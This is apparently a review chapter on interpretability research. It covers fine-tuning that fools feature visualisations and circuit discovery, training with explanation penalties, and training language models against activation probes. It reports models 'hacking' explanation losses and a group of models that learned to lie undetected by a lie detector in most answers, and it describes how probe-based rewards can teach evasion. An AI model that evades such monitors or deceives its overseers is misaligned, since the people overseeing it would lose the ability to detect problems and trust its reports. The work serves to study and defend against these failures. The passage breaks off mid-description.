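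Heatmaps and attention weights explain single predictions, while mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal parts and what they compute. One of its standard tools for image models is feature visualisation, which looks for inputs that make a chosen neuron, or group of neurons, as active as possible. Researchers can search a set of real photographs, or start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the activation is high. The second method produces a synthetic picture, which researchers interpret as showing what the neuron detects.

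Feature visualisation generates synthetic pictures that are unlike any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes*, much as Slack and colleagues exploited LIME's artificial records. They added a small detector to an image classifier to distinguish real photographs from pictures generated during visualisation. One altered neuron, for example, responds to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts during visualisation. Altering every neuron in the last layer this way lowered Top-1 accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they added units that stay inactive on real photographs, which made the visualisations of all 512 channels in a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

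Inspecting the architecture would expose such additions, but Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided them by fine-tuning. Let $q$ be the current picture and $q^t$ the target. Between the region where the search usually starts and the target, they trained the neuron to have the gradient

$$\gamma(q^t - q),$$

which always points at the target. Each search step of size $\epsilon$ then multiplies the remaining distance by $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. If $\epsilon\gamma$ is 0.1, about 1% of the distance remains after 44 steps. A second loss term kept the activations of the whole layer close to their original values on real images.

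In a ResNet-50, this put a Dalmatian's eyes and fur into the picture for the "wolf spider" neuron, though it did not reproduce the full target photograph. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The method worked better on larger networks. Among 16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 points of accuracy during the manipulation, while networks eight times as wide lost 2 to 5 and matched the target at least as well. Heo and colleagues' failure on the small DenseNet121 fits this pattern.

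The researchers' case study is a weapon detector they had trained to label assault rifles as harmless. After the manipulation, the detector's internal feature for rifles still separated rifles from other images perfectly, but the feature's visualisation showed a penguin. An auditor who interpreted features only by their visualisations would find that a "penguin" feature made the detector answer "no weapon", and would miss the problem.

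Checking which real photographs most activated the rifle feature and the spider neuron exposed both manipulations. About 91 of the rifle feature's top 100 photographs were the same before and after manipulation, and none showed a penguin. For the spider neuron, about 72 of the 100 were the same. This check works because Bareeva and colleagues trained the networks to keep their activations on real images, but *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) had already used fine-tuning to change which real photographs rank highest.

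Visualisations can mislead without any manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an ordinary network processes photographs and synthetic pictures of the same class. In the first two-thirds of its layers, activations for a class's synthetic picture differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as activations for photographs of different classes differ from each other. They also proved that knowing where a neuron's activation is highest and lowest doesn't guarantee anything about its activation on other inputs, even if we know that the neuron belongs to a trained network. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that most visualisations are wrong. Zhou, Luo and colleagues, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify statistical biases in the usual methods and propose replacing them with an estimate of how a feature changes the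 distribution of natural images.

### Circuits

A visual circuit is a subnetwork that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour, such as a channel's response to curves. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) asked whether fine-tuning could change circuits as well as visualisations. They found the circuits with an automatic method that scores each filter by multiplying its weights by the derivative of the channel's activation with respect to those weights, then keeps the highest-scoring filters. These scores are a form of gradient-based attribution applied to the network's weights instead of its input.

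Their first manipulation, ProxPulse, targeted both kinds of feature visualisation. For each chosen photograph, it finds a nearby image to which the channel responds weakly and trains the network to respond strongly to it. Another loss term keeps the network's predictions close to the original's. On the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the synthetic pictures of nearly all channels became almost identical, and the real photographs that most activated the channels changed too. Accuracy fell from 56.5% to 56.0%.

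Some of these new visualisations may be faithful, because the channels may have changed too. Nanfack and colleagues ranked images by how strongly they activated each channel and compared the rankings before and after the manipulation. The average rank correlation was 0.75 on the fifth layer but −0.28 on the fourth, so many fourth-layer channels probably detect something different after the manipulation. Bareeva and colleagues criticise the method for allowing such changes, because its loss preserves the network's predictions but doesn't explicitly preserve what happens inside it.

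ProxPulse left the circuits mostly intact. In the channel's circuit that Nanfack and colleagues examined most closely, at least half of the top channels in each earlier layer stayed the same. When they removed low-scoring filters until 30% of the parameters remained, the channel's original visualisation came back. The manipulation evidently relied on filters that contribute little to the channel's normal activity.

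They then designed CircuitBreaker to attack the circuits directly. Its loss lowers the ranking of the filters that originally scored highest for a channel and tries to keep the channel's own visualisation unchanged. AlexNet's accuracy stayed about the same, and the new circuits reproduced their channels' activity about as well as the old ones. In the journal version, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) report that the correlation between old and new filter scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. The manipulation worked less well when they attacked several circuits at once.

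A correlation of 0.6 indicates a moderate change. Either the network now computes the channel's activity in a new way and the new circuit is right, or it still uses the old filters and the scores are wrong. None of the study's four measures can distinguish these possibilities. This could be tested directly by cutting the manipulated network down to the *original* circuit and checking whether the channel still behaves normally.

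Circuits can also be unstable when nobody has manipulated the model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect on the output varies a lot from one input to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can unpredictably change the circuit that a method finds, and offers a fix that works with any discovery method and provably limits this sensitivity. But *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found stable circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in four language models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Three searches on different samples found circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical, and random circuits of the same size performed far worse. These tests concern chance variation, so they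 don't show how the circuits would hold up if a model's owner trained it to hide them.

### Would an intervention reveal the problem?

Interpretability methods can fail in three different ways, and some manipulations combine them.

An explanation method may depend on directions that ordinary training does not constrain. Wang and colleagues' facade and the bank's redundant tax field both exploit this, and gradient-based scores for circuits are probably vulnerable in the same way. Changing the input usually reveals the problem. If the map highlights only stop words, an auditor can delete them and see whether the prediction changes. This check is unreliable if the auditor uses the gradient to choose what to change. Wang and colleagues tested HotFlip, which repeatedly replaces the word with the largest gradient until the prediction changes. With the stop-word facade, HotFlip replaced stop words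 first and became almost useless for finding the words that mattered. Replacing "she" with "he" in a biography needs no gradient and gives a realistic text, so it also avoids the problem with damaged images that Hooker and colleagues measured.

Alternatively, the method may query inputs that never occur in use, as LIME, SHAP and synthetic feature visualisation do. Intervening on the network helps if the inputs are real. In the weapon detector, for example, switching off the supposed penguin feature should change the answers on photographs of rifles and have little effect on photographs of penguins. But switching off a component can itself put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined circuits that researchers had validated by replacing everything outside them with zeros or average values. Many failed when those values varied,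 while a slower method with a mathematical guarantee found circuits of similar size that did not fail. An owner could in principle train a network to behave differently when an auditor replaces its activations, much as Slack and colleagues' classifier behaves differently on artificial records.

Finally, the method may read a part of the network that doesn't drive the output, or only partly drives it. Attention weights are the main example, and intervening in the wrong place can be falsely reassuring. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes activation patching, a standard intervention that replaces chosen internal activations with those from another input. Suppose an auditor instead sets the attention weights on the pronouns to zero in Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM. The model's accuracy stays above 99%, which suggests that it doesn't need the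 pronouns. Removing the pronouns from the text, before the network can spread their information to other words, would show that it does. For the simpler model with long pronoun vectors, setting the weights to zero is enough to show this.

An auditor also has to decide how severe an intervention should be. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests its account of a model by letting an adversary choose which supposedly unimportant parts to remove. It argues that an account shouldn't have to survive every possible removal. Inactive parts of a network add small random errors that normally cancel out, and an adversary who chose separately for each input could make even a correct account fail by removing only the parts whose errors push the output one way. The test therefore makes the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of inputs, so it has to find systematic mistakes in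 the account.

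## When an explanation penalty is meant to fix a model, does the model change?

Training with an explanation penalty sometimes changes the model. In one experiment, it raised a network's accuracy from 55% to about 96% on images where a misleading shortcut no longer worked. A change in the explanation alone could not have done this. In other experiments, the explanation improved a great deal but the network worked much as before. The outcome depends largely on what other ways of getting the right answers the training data allow.

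### One loss with two uses

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the training objective for a well-meant penalty as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(X), y\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\bigl(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\, \text{expl}_X\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $\text{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the explanation that some method gives of the network, and $\text{expl}_X$ is the explanation the developer wants. Heo, Joo and Moon used a loss of the same form to fool saliency maps. They wanted heatmaps that highlight the border of every photograph, while Rieger and colleagues wanted a skin-cancer classifier's explanations to give no importance to coloured patches unrelated to the disease. Heo, Joo and Moon's lazy developer pushed the scores for race and sex to zero in an income classifier, and a developer who sincerely wanted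 a fair classifier might set the same target.

After training, researchers who fool explanations test the network on data from the same source as the training data, hoping that accuracy stays the same, while those who want to fix a network test it on inputs where the shortcut no longer works, hoping that accuracy rises. The second test is much better evidence about what the network uses, because a network that still relied on the shortcut would get those inputs wrong.

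### An illustration: gender and title

In this invented example, a linear model scores people by gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and title (1 for Mr, −1 for Ms), with weights $w_g$ and $w_t$. Everyone's title matches their gender. The scores in the training data come from past discriminatory decisions and equal 0.9 times gender. The model starts with $w_g = 0.9$ and $w_t = 0$, so it fits the data perfectly.

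The developer wants the model to ignore gender and adds a penalty on the gender weight. Since the two columns are identical, the loss is

$$(w_g + w_t - 0.9)^2 + \lambda w_g^2.$$

The penalty pushes $w_g$ down, and the squared error pushes $w_t$ up to compensate. Training ends with $w_g = 0$ and $w_t = 0.9$, so the penalty is zero, but every man still scores 0.9 and every woman −0.9.

The new explanation is correct, since the model no longer uses the gender column. Anyone who looked at the weight on title would see that it is 0.9 and understand what had happened. That would be much harder if the model had spread the 0.9 over fifty fields that each correlate weakly with gender.

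If we delete the title column, the loss becomes $(w_g - 0.9)^2 + \lambda w_g^2$, and its minimum is at $w_g = 0.9/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the weight falls to 0.45, and the gap between a man's score and a woman's halves from 1.8 to 0.9. With $\lambda = 9$ the gap is 0.18. The penalty can now reduce $w_g$ only by changing predictions, so the model fits the old decisions less well.

Training can satisfy an explanation penalty without fitting the training data any worse if some model has both the lowest possible training loss and a penalty of zero. The network also has to be able to implement that model, and gradient descent has to find it.

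Both good and bad routes can satisfy the condition. The model could rely on a stand-in for the forbidden feature, like the title. It could keep using the forbidden feature while only its explanation changes, like the bank's loan model with its redundant tax field. Or it could use the features the developer had in mind, which is what the penalty is for. Penalties meant to fix a model work best when this last kind of route exists and is easy to learn.

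Rieger and colleagues found a real case that resembles the example. They trained small networks on the COMPAS records to predict reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the networks would have recommended incarceration for 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants. When the researchers hid race from the networks, the rates were 44% and 23%, with about the same accuracy. They attributed this to differences between the two groups in other fields, such as age.

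They then used their penalty to make the network give race *more* importance, so that it could learn how the other fields differ between the groups. The shares fell to 39% and 20%, again with no loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because the gap between the groups narrowed only from 21 points with race hidden to 19, and these are averages of five runs that vary by up to 4 points. The results are better evidence that removing a column can leave most of the discrimination in place.

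### Digits with misleading marks

The approach goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Annotators mark which features of each input should not matter, and the researchers penalise the network's gradient there. If $A_{nd}$ is 1 when feature $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, the penalty is

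$$\lambda_1 \sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2.$$

For the two-class model whose probability is $\sigma(k(x_1-0.5))$, the quantity inside the brackets is $k(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the probability. Its size is about 0.24 for $k=1$ and about 20 for $k=20$. A penalty on the gradient of the probability favoured the model that discriminated more, but this penalty, which uses logarithms, penalises that model heavily. Ross and colleagues chose logarithms because they worked best in practice.

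One of their experiments shows what happens when the condition holds and when it fails. They made tiny images in two classes that a network could separate by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and three pixels in the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, networks always learned the corner rule. When the researchers penalised the gradient at the corners, the networks switched to the top-row rule. Annotating about 1,000 images was enough to cause the switch, or 50 if every training batch included them. When the researchers penalised both rules, accuracy fell to chance.

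Their best-known test, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. In the training images the shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so every 3 had a square of shade 180. In the test images the shade was random. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When trained with the penalty on the squares, it matched the 96% that the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST.

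The network could not have achieved this result by hiding its use of the squares, because random shades would still have misled it. The penalty also required it to give up little accuracy. The same network reaches 98% training accuracy on ordinary digits, so it could do nearly as well using the digits' shapes as using the squares.

Ross and colleagues also tried this without annotations. They trained a network, trained a new one with a penalty on whatever the first one's gradient highlighted, and repeated the process. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy. In later rounds, some networks went back to using the squares, probably because the penalty by then also covered much of the digit, so the squares were no worse than anything else.

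Penalising a model for which pixels it uses fails when the shortcut is in the same pixels as the evidence for the right answer. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours at test time. An ordinary network and one trained with the gradient penalty both got 0.2% of the test images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Their own method uses contextual decomposition, an explanation method that splits the class score into the part due to a chosen group of features and the rest. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, since one pixel carries colour but no shape. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, so the network did start to use shape, but it still got more than two-thirds of the digits wrong.

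They ran a similar test on sentences from film reviews. They added "he" or "she" to the training sentences so that the pronoun indicated whether the review was positive or negative, then removed the link at test time. With the penalty, accuracy on the test sentences containing those pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

### A gradient of zero at every training example

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, 2023) argue that a gradient penalty controls the network only near the training examples. The steep logistic curve was one case. The gradient of the raw score revealed the problem there, but that check can also fail. If $x$ is a yes-or-no feature and the raw score is $3x^2 - 2x^3$, the slope is zero at $x=0$ and $x=1$, yet the score rises from 0 to 1 between them.

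They proved a version of this for a standard family of random smooth functions. Even when the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training example, the output still changes with that feature, and the change is small only if the functions are very smooth. They saw the same effect in a small network trained on points in a plane, where the vertical position was irrelevant. The boundary between the classes was vertical at each training point but bent in between. A strong penalty on the size of the network's weights straightened the boundary, but such a penalty also makes it harder for the network to learn from the features that matter.

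They instead change the irrelevant part of each input and train the network to give the right answer anyway, even for the worst change a search can find. This constrains the network's outputs, so the network cannot satisfy it by changing only its explanation. The method works poorly when the irrelevant part is large, because the search then misses many harmful changes. They got their best results by combining it with the gradient penalty.

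Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, also penalise the gradient, but over a region around each example. They move the irrelevant features within a set range and penalise the largest gradient they find. For the curve above, a search that reached $x = 0.5$ would find a slope of 1.5. They cite the work on manipulated explanations as their reason, saying that it makes the gradient at a single point unreliable to train on.

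The table shows the accuracy of these methods, in per cent, on inputs where the shortcut does not help. ISIC is a collection of skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions, and none of the cancers, have a coloured patch beside them. For ISIC, the accuracy is for whichever group of photographs the network classified worst.

| Test | Study | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Best other method in the study |
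|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | Ross and colleagues | 55 | about 96 | |
| Decoy MNIST | Rieger and colleagues | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Decoy MNIST | Ghitu and colleagues | 63.9 | 92.2 | 97.0 |
| Decoy MNIST, harder version | Heo, Piratla and colleagues | 15.1 | 72.5 | 96.9 |
| Inverted colours | Rieger and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 |
| ISIC, worst group | Heo, Piratla and colleagues | 55.9 | 60.2 | 67.5 |
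| ISIC, worst group | Ghitu and colleagues | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 |

Comparisons between rows are risky, partly because Decoy MNIST has an easier and a harder version. In the harder one, the misleading part fills half of the image and swaps sides at random. Rieger and colleagues' method scored 97.2% in their own tests on the easier version, but 14.5% on the harder one. The studies by Heo, Piratla and colleagues and by Ghitu and colleagues also share two authors, so they are not independent.

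Still, the gradient penalty changed the network's behaviour on altered inputs in every row except the inverted colours, though much less on real photographs than on digits with grey squares.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues also measured the gradients on the harder Decoy MNIST, where the explanation was a poor guide to behaviour. The median gradient on the misleading half was 0.0023 for the network trained with the gradient penalty, and 6.7 for a network trained only to withstand changes to that half. The first network was thousands of times better on the measure it was trained to reduce, but the two had similar test accuracies (72.5% and 68.1%). The gradient penalty had shrunk the gradient everywhere, including on the digit. The gradient on the misleading half was about a quarter as large as the gradient on the digit for the first network, and only a twentieth as large for the second.

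The skin photographs may show a related problem. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, as intended. But accuracy on harmless lesions with a patch also rose, from 96.5% to 99.0%, and accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. All three changes would occur if the network had become more likely to call any lesion harmless. It may also have relied less on the patch, but we can't separate the two effects from these figures. For a cancer test, missing another 16 cancers in every 100 would far outweigh the gain on harmless lesions.

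Ghitu and colleagues got similar results on the same collection. The gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%, and the network became insensitive to both the patch and the lesion. Rieger and colleagues found that the gradient penalty made their ISIC classifier worse on every measure, though memory limits kept them from trying many penalty settings.

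### When only the explanation improves

These studies mostly judge a penalty by accuracy. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, asked whether a penalty changes what a model bases its predictions on. They fine-tuned a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, penalising it whenever its explanation disagreed with the words that human annotators had marked as the reason for the label. They then examined the model with held-out explanation methods, meaning ones not used in training.

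The researchers scored each explanation by how well it ranked the human-chosen words above the rest, where 100 is a perfect ranking and 50 is expected from a random one. In one set of runs, they applied the penalty to the top layer's attention weights. In another, they applied it to attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. They either added the penalty to the loss in the usual way or constrained it to stay near the lowest value that training could reach. The held-out tool in the table is DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole model. F1 here is the average over the two classes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

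| Training | Score of the penalised explanation | Score of the held-out tool | F1 on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 (attention), 27.9 (rollout) | 58.5 | 94.36 |
| Top-layer attention, added | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.33 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.45 |
| Rollout, added | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.09 |
| Rollout, forced | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.11 |

With top-layer attention, training satisfied the penalty almost completely with no loss of accuracy, but the held-out tool showed no change in which words mattered. The lower layers had already mixed information between words, as in Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM. Gradient descent produced this misleading kind of equivalent route without anyone trying to deceive. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss.

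Rollout covers every layer, so the model has much less room to lower a rollout penalty without changing which words it relies on. When the researchers simply added the penalty to the loss, training did not reduce it. When they forced it down, the held-out tool showed that the model relied more on the approved words, but accuracy fell by 3 points on the test reviews and by 1 to 2 points on four other collections of reviews. On this task, relying on the words people find convincing seems to make classification less accurate.

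Oddly, the top-layer penalty in the same experiments slightly improved accuracy on all four other collections, by between 0.2 and 2.1 points. Most of the gain came because fewer training runs generalised badly. Results from the other explanation methods suggest that the model's reasons did not get better. The researchers would have concluded the opposite if they had looked only at accuracy and the explanation they trained on, because both improved.

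The study covers one model and one kind of task. Checking with a held-out tool is also not guaranteed to work, since Dimanov and colleagues lowered a feature's importance under six methods by penalising one. But the check revealed the problem here, and it takes few resources to run.

### Data that separate the routes

In the illustration, the model could avoid the penalty without losing accuracy because title and gender always agreed. Suppose clerical errors make them disagree for 10% of people, while the old decisions still follow gender. A model that uses only title now has an average squared error of at least 0.29, while a model that uses gender has an error of zero, so avoiding the penalty reduces accuracy. If the penalty is strong enough to remove the gender weight entirely, the best weight on title is 0.72, and the average gap between men's and women's scores falls from 1.8 to about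 1.15. The predictions change, but most of the discrimination remains because title is still a good clue to gender.

Changing the training data would work better than penalizing explanations. If the data also included a copy of each person's record with gender and title both swapped and the outcome unchanged, training with the ordinary loss would remove the discrimination without an explanation penalty. The best total weight on the two columns would then be zero, because any other value that improves the fit to an original record worsens the fit to its copy just as much.

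This only works if someone knows that the outcome should stay the same and can make the copies. It is easy to swap two fields in a table but harder to change the background of a photograph convincingly, although image generators have helped. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes one such method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which looks for changes to an image that flip the classifier's decision and uses them to create training examples meant to stop the classifier from relying on the shortcut. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

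Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterexamples to the training data, with four other methods. Training data was scarce, and the shortcut worked for almost every image in both the training set and the validation set, which developers use to choose settings. One of the four applied an explanation penalty inside the network, penalising sensitivity to the direction in its activations that represents the shortcut. Adding counterexamples improved results most consistently. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not, so explanations seem useful for finding the shortcut even where training on them is not the best way to remove it. Bender also led the work that introduced Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, so an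 independent comparison would be useful.

Cleaning the training data can also work well. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) reports that removing the shortcut from the training data gave classifiers that consistently beat the original and came close to one trained on clean data. On ISIC, Rieger and colleagues left out every training photograph with a patch. The resulting model scored 0.88 on photographs without patches, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary training scored 0.87 and their penalty scored 0.89, so the penalty was only slightly better than deleting the photographs.

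Penalties are also hard to tune without data in which the shortcut fails. If the shortcut works in the validation set, a network that uses it will score higher there, and the developer will choose too weak a penalty. Ross and colleagues suggest ignoring validation accuracy and raising the penalty until it is about as large as the ordinary loss. Delzer and Bender found that choosing settings was unreliable for all the methods when the validation set had very few images that broke the shortcut. Even a few dozen such images would probably help a developer more than a better explanation method.

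Delzer and Bender also describe how further training can undo a correction to a network's activations. One method they tested finds the direction that represents a feature such as a watermark, then inserts a step that replaces each image's value along that direction with the average for images without the watermark. Later layers can then no longer read the watermark from that direction. But if the developer then trains the whole network, the earlier layers may learn to represent the watermark along another direction, which the inserted step doesn't change, and the correction stops working. Delzer and Bender therefore advise freezing the earlier layers and training only the later ones.

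## What has happened when language models were trained on readings of their activations?

In most of the experiments, the tool that supplied the reading still worked after training. In some it stopped working, and one group of models learned to lie undetected in more than 85% of their answers. The outcome depended mostly on how the reading was used in training and on whether bad behaviour was still rewarded when the tool missed it.

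A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recomputes them at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to detect a concept or behaviour, such as toxicity or lying. The most common kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random bad example above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

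### Training against a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested whether toxicity can still be read from a model's activations after the model is trained on a toxicity probe. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and prompted it to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text-only classifier labelled the responses as toxic or non-toxic, and the researchers trained each probe on 500 labelled responses.

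They used the probe in training in two ways. In the first, they had the original model write five responses to each comment and used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the less toxic response relative to the more toxic one. For comparison, they also picked responses with the text classifier. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added $\lambda\,p(h)$, the probe's toxicity score times a weight, to the loss.

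The table shows the share of toxic responses after training and the AUC of three sets of probes. Held-out probes had learned from other examples and were not used to train the model. Retrained probes learned from the model's activations after training. The original model gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of the comments.

| Training | Toxic responses (%) | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
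|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks | 11 | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training with a probe reduced toxicity, which remained easy to read from the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had an incentive to keep the features that separate good responses from bad ones. This seems doubtful, because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two responses and doesn't reward readable activations. The probe was also used only before training, on the original model's activations, so training put no direct pressure on the reading.

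The first row is the stranger result, because toxicity became much harder to read even though training used no probe. Each row is a single run, so this could be chance, but other work has found that the training method itself affects readability. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to show odd habits, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They used seven training methods and matched how strongly the models showed each habit. Even so, how well four interpretability tools uncovered the same habit varied widely with the training method.

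The fine-tuning results are weak evidence that a reading survives a penalty. The penalty lowered toxic responses only from 38 in 100 to 35, with a sampling error of about five on each figure. Training that barely changes a model is unlikely to make the probe unreliable. The AUC of the single probe used in the penalty did fall, from 0.974 to 0.942, while retrained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz conclude that the model still represented toxicity, but along slightly different directions.

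AUC also wouldn't change if training lowered every response's score by the same amount, because the scores would keep their order, but a detector using the old threshold might then never flag anything. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. Resetting it would require new labelled examples from the trained model.

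### How a reading can enter training

When the probe's score is part of the loss, as in the fine-tuning runs, training sends gradients through the probe. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the activations is $p(1-p)\,w$, so training pushes the activations against $w$ to lower the score. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and a toxic response gives $w \cdot h + b = 3$, a score of 0.95. Moving the activations by 6 units against $w$ gives −3 and a score of 0.05. If later layers can adapt to the shift or read toxicity from another direction, the response need not change. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, accepts in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive versions of this training fail because the model learns to fool the probe.

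A developer can instead compute a reward from the probe. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, each response $y$ receives a reward $R$, and training follows the average of

$$(R - \bar R)\,\nabla \log \pi(y),$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of writing $y$. Responses that beat the average become more likely. The probe affects only the number $R$, so the update contains no information about which way to move the activations. If a response earned a high reward because its activations happened to escape the probe, though, training will also make that more likely. Some experiments combine the two, as one arm of *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) does, and the paper's title is a fair warning about trusting the resulting low scores.

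The probe can also read a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text that the trained model wrote, and the probe's score on the copy's activations serves as the reward. The trained model can't raise this reward by changing its activations alone, since the reward depends only on the text. For the same reason, two models that write the same text get the same reward, even if their internals differ. The case for training on internals was that a loss on outputs can't distinguish such models. A reward from a frozen copy can't either, but it can use knowledge stored in the copy to grade the text.

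*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a forum post from March 2026, ranks these options from worst to best: gradients through the probe, a reward from the probe, a reward from a frozen copy, and a design by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in which the reward cannot affect the part of the model being read.

### Goodfire's reward against hallucination

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's own test of the frozen copy, which aimed to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds the factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates which are false. The model then has to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim. Two more probes read the frozen copy's activations and score the retractions and corrections. The reward is the product of these scores and the original model's grades for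 legibility and relevance.

The trained model and the system around it together produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that reduction came from the system. The trained model alone hallucinated only 10% less. Inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing made it more careful in what followed, which added 35 points, and the corrections themselves added 13. Without the insertions, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained model with the same monitor and insertions achieved about the same reduction, so training clearly helped, but roughly half of the 58% was available without it.

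The reward probes seem to have still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues had the probes choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The corrections succeeded about equally often either way. This comparison covers one training run of 360 steps. Training never targeted the probes that look for false claims. On the trained model, about 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they caught 56% of the false claims.

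Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had cheated in some obvious ways. It made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam.

A bigger concern is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, labelled the probes' training examples and then judged the final results with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes would learn to accept it, training would produce more of it, and the evaluation would count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which reduces this risk. They also say that the model being trained might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation.

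Goodfire suggests keeping some interpretability tools out of training and using them for a final check. Faster tools would supply the training signal, and slower ones, such as models that answer questions about activations, would do the testing. Goodfire calls this hypothetical and acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. Dimanov and colleagues' networks are a small example, since one penalty fooled six explanation methods.

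### When the detector is a lie detector

The closest outside check on the frozen copy comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) also applied their probe to the original model's activations. Their data set has about 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions. In one, a finance chief asks a company's AI system about rumours of a problem with the app's recommendations. According to the instructions, the app recommended inappropriate content to children. The AI admits this in one of the two prepared answers and denies it in the other.

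Cundy and Gleave assumed that cheap human labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless a detector flags it. They assigned a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to the truth and −1 to a detected lie. They trained the detector on 5% of the data, used it to simulate the labellers' choices on the rest, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those choices.

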